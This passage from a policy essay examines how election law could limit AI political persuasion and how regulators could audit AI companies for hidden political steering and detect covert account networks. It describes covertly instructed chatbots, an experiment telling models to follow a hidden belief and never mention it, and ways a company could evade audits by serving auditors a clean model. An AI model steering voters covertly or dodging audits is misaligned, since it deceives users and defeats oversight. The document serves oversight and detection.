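- Means: the operator hides that a machine is talking, hides who pays for or controls it, secretly sets a general-purpose assistant to favour a side, or knowingly gives false information about how to vote.

Requiring two messages leaves out people who only reply "STOP". The 2% alternative is for small contests. In a city where 300,000 people can vote, the threshold would be 6,000, so the rail chatbot, with 10,000 users, would meet it. For fake accounts, the rule counts accounts instead of readers because a platform can count accounts before anyone has read a post.

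Some honest projects would meet all three gates, so the rule needs exemptions. *Governing AI Persuasion*, Lin's proposal for Canada's election law, would exempt news organisations, voters' own non-commercial use and genuine academic research. Without the research exemption, a ban could stop the experiments that show legislators how persuasive chatbots are, since some of these experiments hide the chatbot's aim from thousands of people.

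| Gate | Evidence that settles it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: conversations | Logs of phone numbers or user accounts | The deployer, its texting supplier and the provider |
| Scale: accounts | Login, device and payment records | The platform |
| Scale: money | Invoices and bank records | The payer, its suppliers and its bank |
| Purpose | Contracts, sales pitches and the chatbot's instructions | The deployer and its suppliers |
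| Means: hidden machine or sponsor | Transcripts, compared with payment records | Voters have the transcripts, banks the payments |
| Means: covert steering | Hidden instructions and training records | The provider |
| Means: false voting information | Transcripts, compared with official notices; instructions that show the operator knew | Voters and election offices; the deployer |

An outsider with no legal powers could spot a missing notice or a wrong polling date, but establishing the rest requires the power to demand records.

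### Two rival rules

A fair trial of the draft rule needs strong competitors. Both rivals here use the same purpose gate.

The technique rule applies at the same scale. The regulator takes a random sample of 1,000 replies or posts, and two trained markers check each against a short published list of techniques: threats, invented deadlines, exaggerated dangers and false claims about what the neighbours think. The operator breaks the rule if both markers find a listed technique in more than 20% of the sample. That limit lies between the rates Akbulut and colleagues found in their policy experiments, 8.8% for a chatbot told not to deceive and 30.3% for one told to manipulate. The rule covers manipulation done openly, and enforcing it doesn't require tracing the sponsor.

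The effect rule forbids an operator from moving a vote, or public support for a bill, by 0.1 percentage points or more. It counts only movement beyond what a balanced chatbot would cause on the same issue, so people who change their minds because the facts favour one side don't count against the operator. The rule addresses a concern described in *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging AI's influence on people's views, that a widespread political bias could shift the balance of support in an undemocratic way. That could happen even if every statement were true and every sponsor were named.

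The effect rule fixes the lasting effect per person in advance to stop lawyers from disputing every estimate. A persuasive conversation counts as 3.3 points, the third that remains of an initial 10-point effect. An advertisement or post counts as 0.7 points. Remarks slipped into everyday chatbot use count as 1 point per user, the best estimate from the eight-week stealth experiment.

Once the law fixes these figures, though, the effect rule becomes a limit on audience size. In a country with 60 million voters, a chatbot would reach 0.1 points after persuasive conversations with 1.8 million of them (3%), regardless of how good its arguments were.

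### Six invented cases

Suppose the following operations all take place in that country in the 90 days before a national election.

- A party's chatbot talks with 2 million voters. It says that it is an AI and names the party, and 6% of its replies contain a listed technique.
- A firm runs 1,200 fake accounts, which reach 80,000 people with calm and mostly accurate posts about the candidates.
- A provider secretly instructs its assistant to favour a bill that would cut taxes on data centres. The assistant has 30 million users, all of them voters.
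- A volunteer has AI draft 500 posts and publishes them under her own name to 20,000 readers.
- A party advertisement, labelled as AI-made and carrying the party's name, shows an invented riot under a rival government. Three million people see it.
- An AI canvasser that discloses what it is and who sent it talks with 400,000 voters. It exaggerates dangers in a third of its replies.

| Operation | Draft rule | Technique rule | Effect rule (estimated shift in points) |
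|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled campaign chatbot | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden (0.11) |
| 1,200 fake accounts | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed (0.001) |
| Provider favouring a bill | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden (0.5) |
| Volunteer with 500 posts | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed (near zero) |
| Labelled advertisement | Allowed | Depends on the markers | Allowed (0.04) |
| Canvasser playing on fear | Allowed | Forbidden if the markers agree | Allowed (0.02) |

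The volunteer is the only case on which all three rules agree. The draft rule allows what she does because she has one account and doesn't hide, so nobody has to determine how much of the writing was hers, as they would under a rule about AI tools. California's campaign watchdog, the FPPC, proposed such a rule in *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure* (2026), which exempts political advertisements from its AI label if the software only helped with grammar, spelling or word choice. If posts counted as advertisements, the exemption wouldn't cover someone who had AI draft whole posts.

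The labelled chatbot is the best argument against the effect rule. The party has clearly told voters who is speaking, but it would break the rule because 2 million people chose to talk to the chatbot. To comply, it would have to switch the chatbot off at 1.8 million users, perhaps a week before the vote.

The effect rule may well be correct that the 1,200 fake accounts change almost nothing. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) notes that during Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. One reason to ban the accounts anyway is that the ban barely restricts honest campaigners, because none of them needs 1,200 invented people. Another is that waiting for a measurable effect means acting after the vote, if at all.

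Schroeder and colleagues also support the draft rule's approach to such networks. They want platforms and regulators to look at where messages come from and how accounts coordinate, so that no central body has to decide what is true. They concede that genuine grassroots campaigns also post in sudden bursts, and that operators may train their AI agents to imitate those campaigns. The draft rule therefore depends on whether the people behind the accounts exist. If 1,200 real supporters posted the party's prepared text, they would be within the law.

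The Regulatory Review reports that in June 2026 OpenAI disclosed a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write posts aimed at American opinion on tariffs, AI policy and data centres. Because of its purpose gate, the draft rule would cover such posts only if they were tied to a bill or a vote. Widening the gate to "any political subject" would cover the rest, but it would also cover almost every advocacy group in the country.

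The provider's verdict under the effect rule is uncertain because the 1-point figure behind it is very imprecise. Under the draft rule, the evidence is the instruction itself, and a slanted answer would not be enough. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, describes tests by the Dutch data protection authority in which popular chatbots heavily over-recommended two of 15 parties, though nothing suggests that anyone had instructed the chatbots to favor them.

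Brazil's electoral court chose a simpler rule in March 2026 and banned chatbots from giving voting advice. Anyone can check compliance by asking a chatbot whom to vote for. Erikson objects that the ban takes away help from people who find party platforms hard to use, and would prefer independent audits. The ban also might not cover this provider, whose assistant praises a bill without recommending a candidate.

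People who agree about everything else disagree about the advertisement. The technique rule would require markers to decide how likely a riot is, and politicians disagree about that. If the scene showed a real candidate saying something he never said, more laws might apply. The proposed California rule would require a label, and Senator Schiff's AI Ads Act might forbid the scene. The draft rule allows the advertisement because opponents can see it and answer it.

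The draft rule's most uncomfortable result is that it lets the frightening canvasser pass. Opponents can't see its 400,000 private conversations, and naming the sponsor doesn't make an exaggerated danger less frightening. But the technique rule might not stop the canvasser either. If two markers each flagged a third of the replies but agreed no more often than by chance, both would flag only about 11% of the sample, and the canvasser would pass. The small sample relabelled for Akbulut and colleagues showed that agreement could be that poor. A better remedy is to make the canvasser state its purpose as well as its sponsor, which roughly halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

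### Choosing the number

Why 10,000 voters, and not 1,000 or 100,000? The answer depends on which mistake costs more.

Take operators who hide their sponsor and talk with about 10,000 voters. Some are fronts, like the construction firm's chatbot. Others are people like McIntyre, with decent reasons for staying anonymous. Let p be the share that are fronts, M the cost of missing a front, and C the cost of wrongly catching an honest operator. Covering operators of this size is worthwhile if

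p × M > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + M)

Suppose missing a front does 100 units of harm. Making an honest operator fill in a form does 1 unit of harm, making it name itself publicly does 10, and punishing it does 100. Registration is then worthwhile if more than about 1% of these operators are fronts, public disclosure if more than 9% are, and punishment if more than 50% are.

These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If missing a front does only 20 units of harm, the share needed for punishment rises to 83%. Nobody can measure the damage from one hidden sponsor well enough to settle the figures, so legislators have to use their judgement and should publish their reasons.

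Whatever the exact figures, the sum supports starting light duties at smaller sizes than heavy ones, because mistakes about light duties do less harm. The draft rule could have three tiers, with the lower two set as fractions of the ban's limit.

| Tier | Voters in conversation | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Register | 1,000 | Tell the regulator who runs the system, and keep its instructions and transcripts |
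| Disclose | 5,000 | Tell every voter that it is an AI, who pays for it and what it is trying to achieve |
| Forbidden | 10,000 | Face the ban's penalties for any forbidden means |

An operator with no notice would be ordered to add one if it had 7,000 conversations, and would be breaking the ban if it had 12,000. Legislators are already working on the disclosure tier. A New Jersey bill, listed in FastDemocracy's *A 4729* (2026), would require disclosure when generative AI runs a chatbot that gives out election information. For the records, Lin suggests a written "instruction set" that lists what the chatbot may promote or oppose, which claims it must not make, and when it must hand the conversation over to a person.

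The registration tier should be confidential. La Raja (2013), in *Political Participation and Civic Courage*, used a 2011 national survey to test how potential donors react when giving $1, $50 or $100 would put their names on the internet. According to the Institute for Free Speech, some gave less than the disclosure threshold and others gave nothing, especially people whose neighbours held different views. The institute campaigns against many disclosure rules, but the finding is plausible. Respondents were reacting to publicity, so a register that only the regulator can read should deter fewer people.

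### Operators who stay just under the line

People who know where a fixed threshold is will stop just short of it, as La Raja's donors did. Charities have done the same with their reported income to avoid a longer tax form. The construction firm could stop its rail chatbot after conversations with 5,999 voters.

Stopping at 5,999 would do little damage by itself. A firm that does so has kept its operation small, which is partly what the limit is for, and the tiers have already required it to register and name itself, so it has little left to gain by staying below the line.

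Splitting the work among several chatbots is a worse problem. Ten of the firm's chatbots, each stopping at 5,500 voters, would reach 55,000 people, so the rule has to add them together. The method matters, since adding up the wrong totals can leave a loophole, as it does in American campaign finance law. *Hidden Donors*, a study of campaign finance data, explains that a federal campaign committee has to report an individual donor only after that person has given it $200 in total. The law adds up gifts to each committee separately, so someone who gives $150 to each of ten committees can give $1,500 without appearing in any report.

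The draft rule should therefore add up everything the same person pays for or controls over any 90-day period instead of each calendar quarter. It can also forbid splitting outright, as the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms does. Under an article of that law reproduced in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, a company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get round the numerical thresholds, and the European Commission can demand information if it suspects a company has done so.

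Twenty residents' groups that buy texting software from the same supplier are separate operators, even if their bots sound alike. A shared supplier should prompt the regulator to ask a question, but the regulator should combine the groups' totals only if they share money or control.

### Presumptions and review dates

Control is often hard to prove, so a presumption can help. Under the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), the Commission presumes that a platform service is an important gateway between businesses and customers if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company can then try to show that its service is not such a gateway.

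An election law could presume that 50 accounts have one operator if they share a payment card or a device. The account holders could rebut that presumption by showing that they are real people who use the same library computer. Lin would presume that a chatbot is partisan advocacy if a party, a candidate or a regulated campaign group runs it, which would settle the purpose gate in most cases. The means gate should have no presumption, because the state ought to prove deception before it punishes anyone for it.

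The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, objects that the European presumption is lopsided. A company has to "manifestly call into question" its gateway status, while the Commission can use softer evidence to pursue a service below the thresholds, as it did with Apple's iPadOS. A campaign could reasonably fear similar treatment from a hostile government. The draft rule should apply the same standard of proof to both sides and give the regulator no discretion to punish anyone below the thresholds.

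It should also be faster. When Apple argued in November 2025 that its maps and advertising services should be exempt from the presumption, the Commission had 45 working days to assess the arguments, and those nine weeks are longer than many election campaigns.

Any thresholds legislators choose will soon be out of date because chatbot use is growing so fast. The Digital Markets Act has a review clause, and the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) accompanied the review in April 2026. An AI ban could go further and let its thresholds lapse after each general election unless the legislature renews them, using the register's data on the size of real operations. Changes in the six months before an election should wait until afterwards, so that a majority can't adjust the thresholds to suit its own campaign.

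### Thresholds that others have published

AI companies and researchers have mostly proposed thresholds for a model's abilities or effects, and several left the numbers out.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* graded models' persuasiveness on four levels. A model was "medium" if it was as persuasive as ordinary human writing or a conversation with a typical person. It was "high" if it matched "a country-wide change agent", and OpenAI would not release a model that was still high after safeguards. The sample tests had "X%" in place of actual limits. Current models out-argue champion debaters, so they are above medium, but nobody could tell from these definitions whether they are high.

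OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the criteria the company used when it later dropped the scale. It limits formal tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example closer to a scale gate, in which misuse of a model increases the reach of misinformation by "x%" and engagement with it passes "y%". The paper leaves these figures blank too, but it advises that a threshold should leave a margin of safety. It also advises against covering every statistically significant effect, because that would discourage companies from measuring small effects. The paper cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds.

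A threshold doesn't help if every model exceeds it. In one experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, had persuasion success rates between 82% and 99%. Any limit below 82% would cover all six, so a regulator couldn't use it to identify which ones people were misusing.

The choice of baseline is also in dispute. Google DeepMind considers what rival models can already do when it decides whether the added risk of a release is acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls this a slippery slope, because each company can point to the last release while the total risk keeps growing. An effect rule that used rival chatbots as its baseline would have the same flaw. Chen and colleagues compare chatbots with campaign advertisements instead. That baseline is steadier, but newer chatbots already exceed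 it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports such thresholds but warns that they may give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. It recommends that the thresholds inform decisions without determining them. That is sensible for an estimate of risk, and it is another reason to keep the effect rule out of criminal law. A count of voters or accounts can have more influence on a decision, because an investigator can check it against the records of a phone company or a platform.

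Lin proposes no minimum audience. The proposal relies on Canada's existing spending limits and counts the costs of building and running a chatbot as campaign expenses. It would require disclosure all year. The proposal would be quick to adopt because much of it needs only new guidance from the election authority. But its presumption of advocacy covers only parties, candidates and regulated groups, so it would miss a construction firm that never registered. The draft rule therefore applies its duties to anyone who reaches the threshold.

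## Auditing an AI company for hidden political steering

Covert steering of Grok came to light in May 2025 because it was clumsy. The chatbot brought up "white genocide" in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez and colleagues recount. Users noticed at once, and Grok was back to normal within hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

xAI blamed a change that someone had made on 14 May to Grok's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company adds to every conversation. The company's statement, reported by IT-Online, called the change unauthorised and said it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made it had got round xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

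xAI did not name the person or explain how one employee could do this. It never published the altered prompt either, as Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, found when they wanted to use it in an experiment. Grok itself produced what it presented as the wording, but chatbots often make such things up.

A similar incident had happened in February, when Grok briefly blocked results containing claims that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed that change on an employee who had come from OpenAI (Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Both explanations may be true, but outsiders could not check whether anyone senior had asked for the changes.

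After the May episode, xAI promised more checks, a round-the-clock monitoring team and publication of Grok's system prompts. Access to old prompts allows a much better test. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the prompts xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left (FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences*, 2025).

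A ban on covert steering might not cover those updates. Musk had complained publicly that Grok was too "woke" and said he was working on it. Most users never read a system prompt, but a company that publishes its prompts and announces its aims can fairly argue that it hid nothing.

### Asking matched questions

An outside auditor who suspects steering can start by making matching requests for each side of an issue. For the rail referendum, the auditor would ask a general-purpose assistant for the best case for the line and then the best case against it. If the first answer is a detailed essay and the second is two sentences and a warning, the auditor can tell that the assistant has treated the sides unequally without knowing which side is right.

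Anthropic has published a set of such paired requests. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test several companies' models and also introduces a stricter test. The new test has 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and 1,000 paired requests to praise or criticise them. An AI judge scores how similar the two answers are in tone and framing, and separately scores how helpful each answer is.

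| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's requests) | Similar tone and framing (stricter test) | Helpfulness (stricter test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Grok 4.3 was the least balanced of the five models on every test, but the other models' scores varied widely from test to test. A company could advertise its 90% while a critic quoted 38% for the same model. This is another reason for a regulator to set a single test for every company.

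Even then, small differences in scores mean little. Anthropic reports 95% for Opus 4.7 on its own even-handedness test, five points more than Phan and colleagues found. The two evaluations may have used different judges or settings.

The system prompt certainly matters in an audit. Anthropic adds instructions about even-handedness to conversations on its website, but developers who use the model through its API (the connection for other companies' software) don't get them automatically. When Phan and colleagues added those instructions, Opus 4.7's score for similar tone rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, while its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. An auditor who tests only the API therefore isn't measuring how the model behaves for voters who use the website.

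In October 2026, OpenAI objected that a test of its model didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, had asked two models through their APIs whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%.

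A field audit by Princeton researchers lends some support to OpenAI's position. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the midterms. AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. Convovo's figures show which way the models lean when forced to choose, but provide little evidence of what an ordinary voter reads.

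The Princeton researchers also tested whether ChatGPT gives different people different answers. Each participant asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The difference between the two memory-off answers shows how much the wording varies by chance, and any extra difference with memory on must come from personalisation.

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, mostly through what they emphasised. The results are preliminary and the shift is tiny, roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. But an auditor who uses only new accounts would miss it, along with any larger slant that a company applied to particular kinds of user. An outside audit therefore needs accounts that represent both parties, either real ones or test accounts with a believable history.

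### Telling steering from ordinary bias

None of these scores proves steering, because a model can pick up a slant from its training without anyone intending it. Grok 4.3's 53% is a good reason to ask xAI questions, but not to fine the company.

A model's usual position on a political scale is even weaker evidence. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models a 70-item political questionnaire under 12 system prompts, ranging from revolutionary left to hardline authoritarian, and once without one. The prompt explained about 88% of the variation in economic answers and 93% in social answers, while the choice of model explained under 3%.

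The researchers chose extreme prompts, which partly explains the large effect, but extreme prompts did not guarantee that the models would follow them with so little resistance. Anyone who controls the system prompt can move a leading model's answers to almost any political position, so an auditor learns more from a change in those answers than from their starting point.

Kröger and Barkett tested a way to detect such changes from outside. The auditor asks the chatbot a fixed set of questions many times in January and again in February. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each month, and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles all the answers into two random groups, many times, and measures the similarity each time. If the random groups almost never differ as much as the real months do, something has changed.

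The method was right in 95% to 100% of trials. In the hardest trials, the researchers told models to believe a conspiracy theory, let it guide their answers and never mention it. The method still detected nearly every altered prompt, even though the questions were about politics in general.

It also raises false alarms. Even a spelling mistake in a system prompt can set it off. The researchers also accepted a 5% risk of error in each test, so an auditor who tested a single topic every week would expect two or three false alarms a year from chance alone.

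To find out what caused an alarm, the auditor can add questions unrelated to politics. Suppose an assistant's answers about the rail line turn favourable one week in March. If its gardening answers changed that week too, the provider probably released a new model. If only the rail answers changed, steering is more likely, although they could also have changed because the assistant found a new official report on the line through web search.

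The auditor should therefore repeat the questions with search switched off. When Convovo did this, Grok declined to choose a candidate in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). With search on, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, in 23%. So Grok's choices seem to have depended heavily on its sources. The auditor would need the company's own records to find out whether anyone there had picked those sources for political reasons.

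### What to look for inside the company

The most useful record is a complete history of the system prompt. Each entry should include the full text, the time of the change, who wrote it and who approved it.

A company under investigation might rewrite its prompt history, but software can make this easy to detect. For each entry, the software computes a short code, called a hash, from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. Changing one word of an old entry therefore changes its hash and every later one. If the company electronically signs the latest hash and sends it to the regulator every day, the regulator can later check the full record against those hashes. The prompts themselves stay private until the regulator has a reason to inspect them.

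This shows that nobody has altered the record, but the record may still be incomplete. Convovo noticed that some of its requests to Grok contained extra instructions the user couldn't see. They may have been harmless, but they show that a model may receive more than a single published prompt.

An auditor can test for hidden steering by running the recorded prompt on the same model and comparing the answers with those the public gets. The method Kröger and Barkett use is well suited to this, because Levin and colleagues originally designed it to tell whether a service is using a particular prompt. If the answers differ, the company should have to explain why.

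A company can also steer a model during training, so the auditor needs the instructions given to the people and AI systems that grade the model's answers, and the examples they worked from. A small amount of training material can be enough to change a model. Phan and colleagues used about 1,000 training prompts to make a small open-weight model more balanced, which raised its score for similar tone from 20.9% to 61.5%. Someone could probably add bias with a similar amount of effort, and a thousand examples are easy to overlook among millions.

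To audit search, the auditor should ask for any list of sources the company promotes or blocks. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions before it answered some questions. xAI then instructed the model to stop relying on them (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views*, 2025). An auditor who read only the final answers might not have learned where the opinions came from.

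Documents rarely record informal spoken requests, so the auditor should interview the engineers who can change the prompt, separately and without their managers, and ask who requested each political change and why. These interviews can reveal motives that no test of the chatbot could show. For example, a change may be recorded as "improve neutrality" when three engineers remember an order to stop the chatbot from criticising a senator.

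Engineers will be frank only if they won't lose their jobs for it. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects staff at the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so a secretly partisan chatbot would not qualify. A ban should therefore explicitly allow staff to report covert steering to the regulator, even if their contracts require confidentiality.

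### Checking real conversations

Test questions and internal records still don't show what the chatbot has been telling voters. The company has those conversations and has so far done most of the research on them itself.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. A version of GPT-5 grades the answers for five kinds of bias, such as one-sided coverage and the model presenting political opinions as its own. OpenAI applied the same grading to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias.

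That figure is a share of all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If politics makes up about half a percent of ChatGPT's conversations, as Free Systems found for Claude, 0.01% of all responses could be as much as 2% of the political ones. OpenAI also left out web search, which people asking about candidates often need, from its test questions.

In Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Anka Reuel of Stanford says of AI companies' usage reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

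Anthropic tried to answer this in 2026 by letting three outside groups study conversations with Claude. They were a lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) calls it, as far as the company knows, the first time outsiders have run public independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. None of the three studied political steering, but a steering audit could work in much the same way:

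1. The researchers write a fixed list of questions about each conversation, such as "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?"
2. They try the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they can read the originals and see whether the answers make sense. Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff then review the final list.
3. Claude answers the questions for about 250,000 real conversations per study, all from April and May 2026. The researchers never see the conversations.
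4. Software counts the multiple-choice answers. It sorts the open-ended ones into groups of similar answers, which Claude describes, and drops any group with too few people or conversations.
5. Anthropic's staff read every group description before they release the results, and remove or edit some of them.

Anthropic removed or edited less than 5% of the material in each study. In the Stanford study, it removed or edited 1.9% of the groups, covering 4.28% of the conversations. Anthropic says it cut descriptions of how people had got round its safeguards and explained each cut to the researchers. It also withdrew the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that bad wording had made them misleading.

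To test the privacy protections, Anthropic gave the results to specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone. They identified no one, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the company will raise the minimum group size substantially.

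This is good evidence that outsiders can study private conversations safely, but it is less clear that they can trust the answers. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to find a problem when the question assumes one, and that its judgements about a model's behaviour, unlike its topic labels, have not been validated. Mistakes are hard to catch because no one can read the original conversations.

An auditor looking for steering should therefore ask Claude a narrow question that it can easily answer with "no", such as "Did the assistant argue for one side of a political issue that the user had not raised?" But Claude would be judging its own answers, and if Anthropic had trained it to treat one party's views as common sense, it might not notice them. The auditor could guard against this by first testing Claude's judgments on conversations with a known slant, and by having another company's model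 mark the same sample.

The pilot also left out everyone who uses Claude through an API or a Team or Enterprise account. That matters less for covert steering, which a provider would most likely aim at its ordinary users. But if the rail chatbot ran on Claude, it would have used the API, so the sample would have missed its 10,000 conversations.

### How many conversations an auditor needs

Suppose a provider's hidden instruction shows up in a share p of all conversations. The chance that a random sample of n conversations contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor needs

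n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

which for small p is roughly 3 ÷ p. In the eight-week stealth experiment, the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the treatment group's conversations. At that rate, 87 conversations are enough. If steering shows in only 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000. That is a realistic figure for an election, because it is what would happen if politics made up 0.5% of conversations and the company slanted one in five of them.

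These samples are small by the standards of Anthropic's pilot. But including a steered conversation in the sample isn't enough to prove steering, because a chatbot with no hidden instruction may also bring up basic income when someone worries about losing a job to AI, and the AI judge will sometimes flag a slant that isn't there.

If the judge wrongly flags 1% of an ordinary chatbot's conversations, it would flag about 30 in a sample of 3,000. If the company were steering 0.1% of conversations, the judge would flag about three more, and an auditor couldn't distinguish that increase from chance variation.

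The auditor needs a comparison model, ideally the same model without the suspect instruction. Velez and colleagues took messages that people had sent before the experiment began, ran them through the chatbot again with the persuasive instruction added, and counted how often it brought up basic income. An auditor could do the reverse and replay a sample of real messages with the instruction removed. Replays can test only one reply at a time, since nobody knows what the user would have written next, but that is enough to compare rates.

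With a judge that flags 1% of innocent conversations, and the same error rates as in the earlier calculation for votes, the numbers are:

| Share of conversations steered | To include at least one | To show a difference from the comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 87 | About 350 for each model |
| 1% | 299 | About 2,300 for each model |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 163,000 for each model |

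The last figure is about two-thirds of one of the pilot's samples, so a large provider could handle a sample that size. Looking only at political conversations would help much more. If the steering affects one in five of those, a few dozen for each model would be enough to detect it. The auditor would still have to search thousands of conversations to find them, but an AI system can sort conversations by topic fairly reliably.

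### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic picked its three partners partly because it already knew and trusted them. It paid for the analysis of Claude's data, and its staff made the final decision on what to release. But it could object to a write-up only to correct errors or to protect privacy, confidential information and its safeguards, and the researchers may publish findings that embarrass the company.

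Those terms are generous for a research project but would work poorly for an investigation, because a company that was steering its chatbot could choose other partners, offer data from a month with little to find, or decline to take part. An auditor who hopes to be hired again also has a reason not to look too closely.

Anthropic is giving a METR team access similar to an employee's so that it can evaluate the safety of the company's systems. This kind of access is probably the best way to learn what happens inside an AI company, but METR still needed Anthropic's consent to get it.

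Under a ban, the regulator should appoint the auditor and choose the dates, and AI companies should pay for the audits through a levy that doesn't depend on the results. The auditor should have no other business with the company and should be free to publish. Few qualified people may meet these conditions, since the companies employ or fund much of the field.

Because the regulator reports to politicians, a government that disliked an assistant's answers about its record could send in auditors the month before an election, and the company might soften the answers to get the auditors to leave. Drawing auditors by lot from a list approved by the main parties would reduce this risk. Publishing the test questions and marking scheme after each audit would also help, because the government's opponents could then repeat the audit.

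### What an audit can miss

Steering aimed at a few people is very hard to find. Suppose an assistant has 30 million users and its owner wants to influence 10,000 undecided voters in one district. If those voters use it as much as everyone else and 3.4% of their conversations contain the message, about one in 88,000 of all conversations contains it. The auditor would need to sample about 264,000 conversations at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one of these.

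The privacy rules make this steering even harder to detect. A tool like Anthropic's drops small groups of conversations so that nobody can identify the people in them, so it would drop those voters' conversations. The better approach is to search the company's software for any rule that changes political answers according to a user's location, age or opinions. Test accounts might also reveal the steering if the auditor guessed the right district.

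Steering through training leaves no edit to find in the system prompt, and removing the prompt won't remove the slant. If the slant was present at release, outsiders have no earlier answers from that model to compare. The auditor can compare the model with its predecessor and read any written training instructions, but a company that gave the instructions orally could say the slant was an accident. Without a witness, an auditor might be unable to prove otherwise.

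A company could also evade an audit by working out which accounts or questions belonged to it and sending them to a clean version of the chatbot, while voters got the steered one. Using volunteers' own accounts, as the Princeton researchers did, makes this much harder. So does comparing test answers with a sample of live conversations from the same week, as long as someone other than the company draws the sample.

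## Finding covert networks and checking campaigns and platforms

An audit of an AI company won't reveal a covert network whose operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Investigators have to find such a network from what its accounts do in public and from the traces its operator leaves with platforms, web hosts and banks.

### What gives a network away

Investigators look for traits that unconnected accounts rarely share. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by Alethea, a firm that tracks online threats, describes more than 50 fake accounts that appeared on X in October 2026, four weeks before the US midterms. They belonged to Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation known for cloning the websites of real newspapers. The operator had created them all on 6 and 7 September. Each account posted once, and the posts came in bursts timed to the second.

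More than 1,000 other accounts, most of them created on 5 October, then quoted those posts in popular conversations. Each account did this only about once every 14 minutes, which would not look odd for one person, but together they posted about 80 times a minute. The links led through 16 throwaway web addresses and a single redirect server to three fake news sites, whose addresses the operator had registered on the same day in May 2025.

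Any one of these facts could have an innocent explanation. Many people join X on the same day, and football fans post within seconds of a goal. It is much harder to explain innocently why accounts that joined on the same day also post at the same time and link to the same server.

Payment records can be even stronger evidence, because people seldom pay for strangers' accounts. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency paid in roubles for some of its Facebook advertisements about American politics. But outside researchers can't see who paid for an account or a web server, so they rely mostly on timing, wording and web addresses.

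### How AI hides the wording

Repeated wording is a weaker clue now that AI can reword a message for every account.

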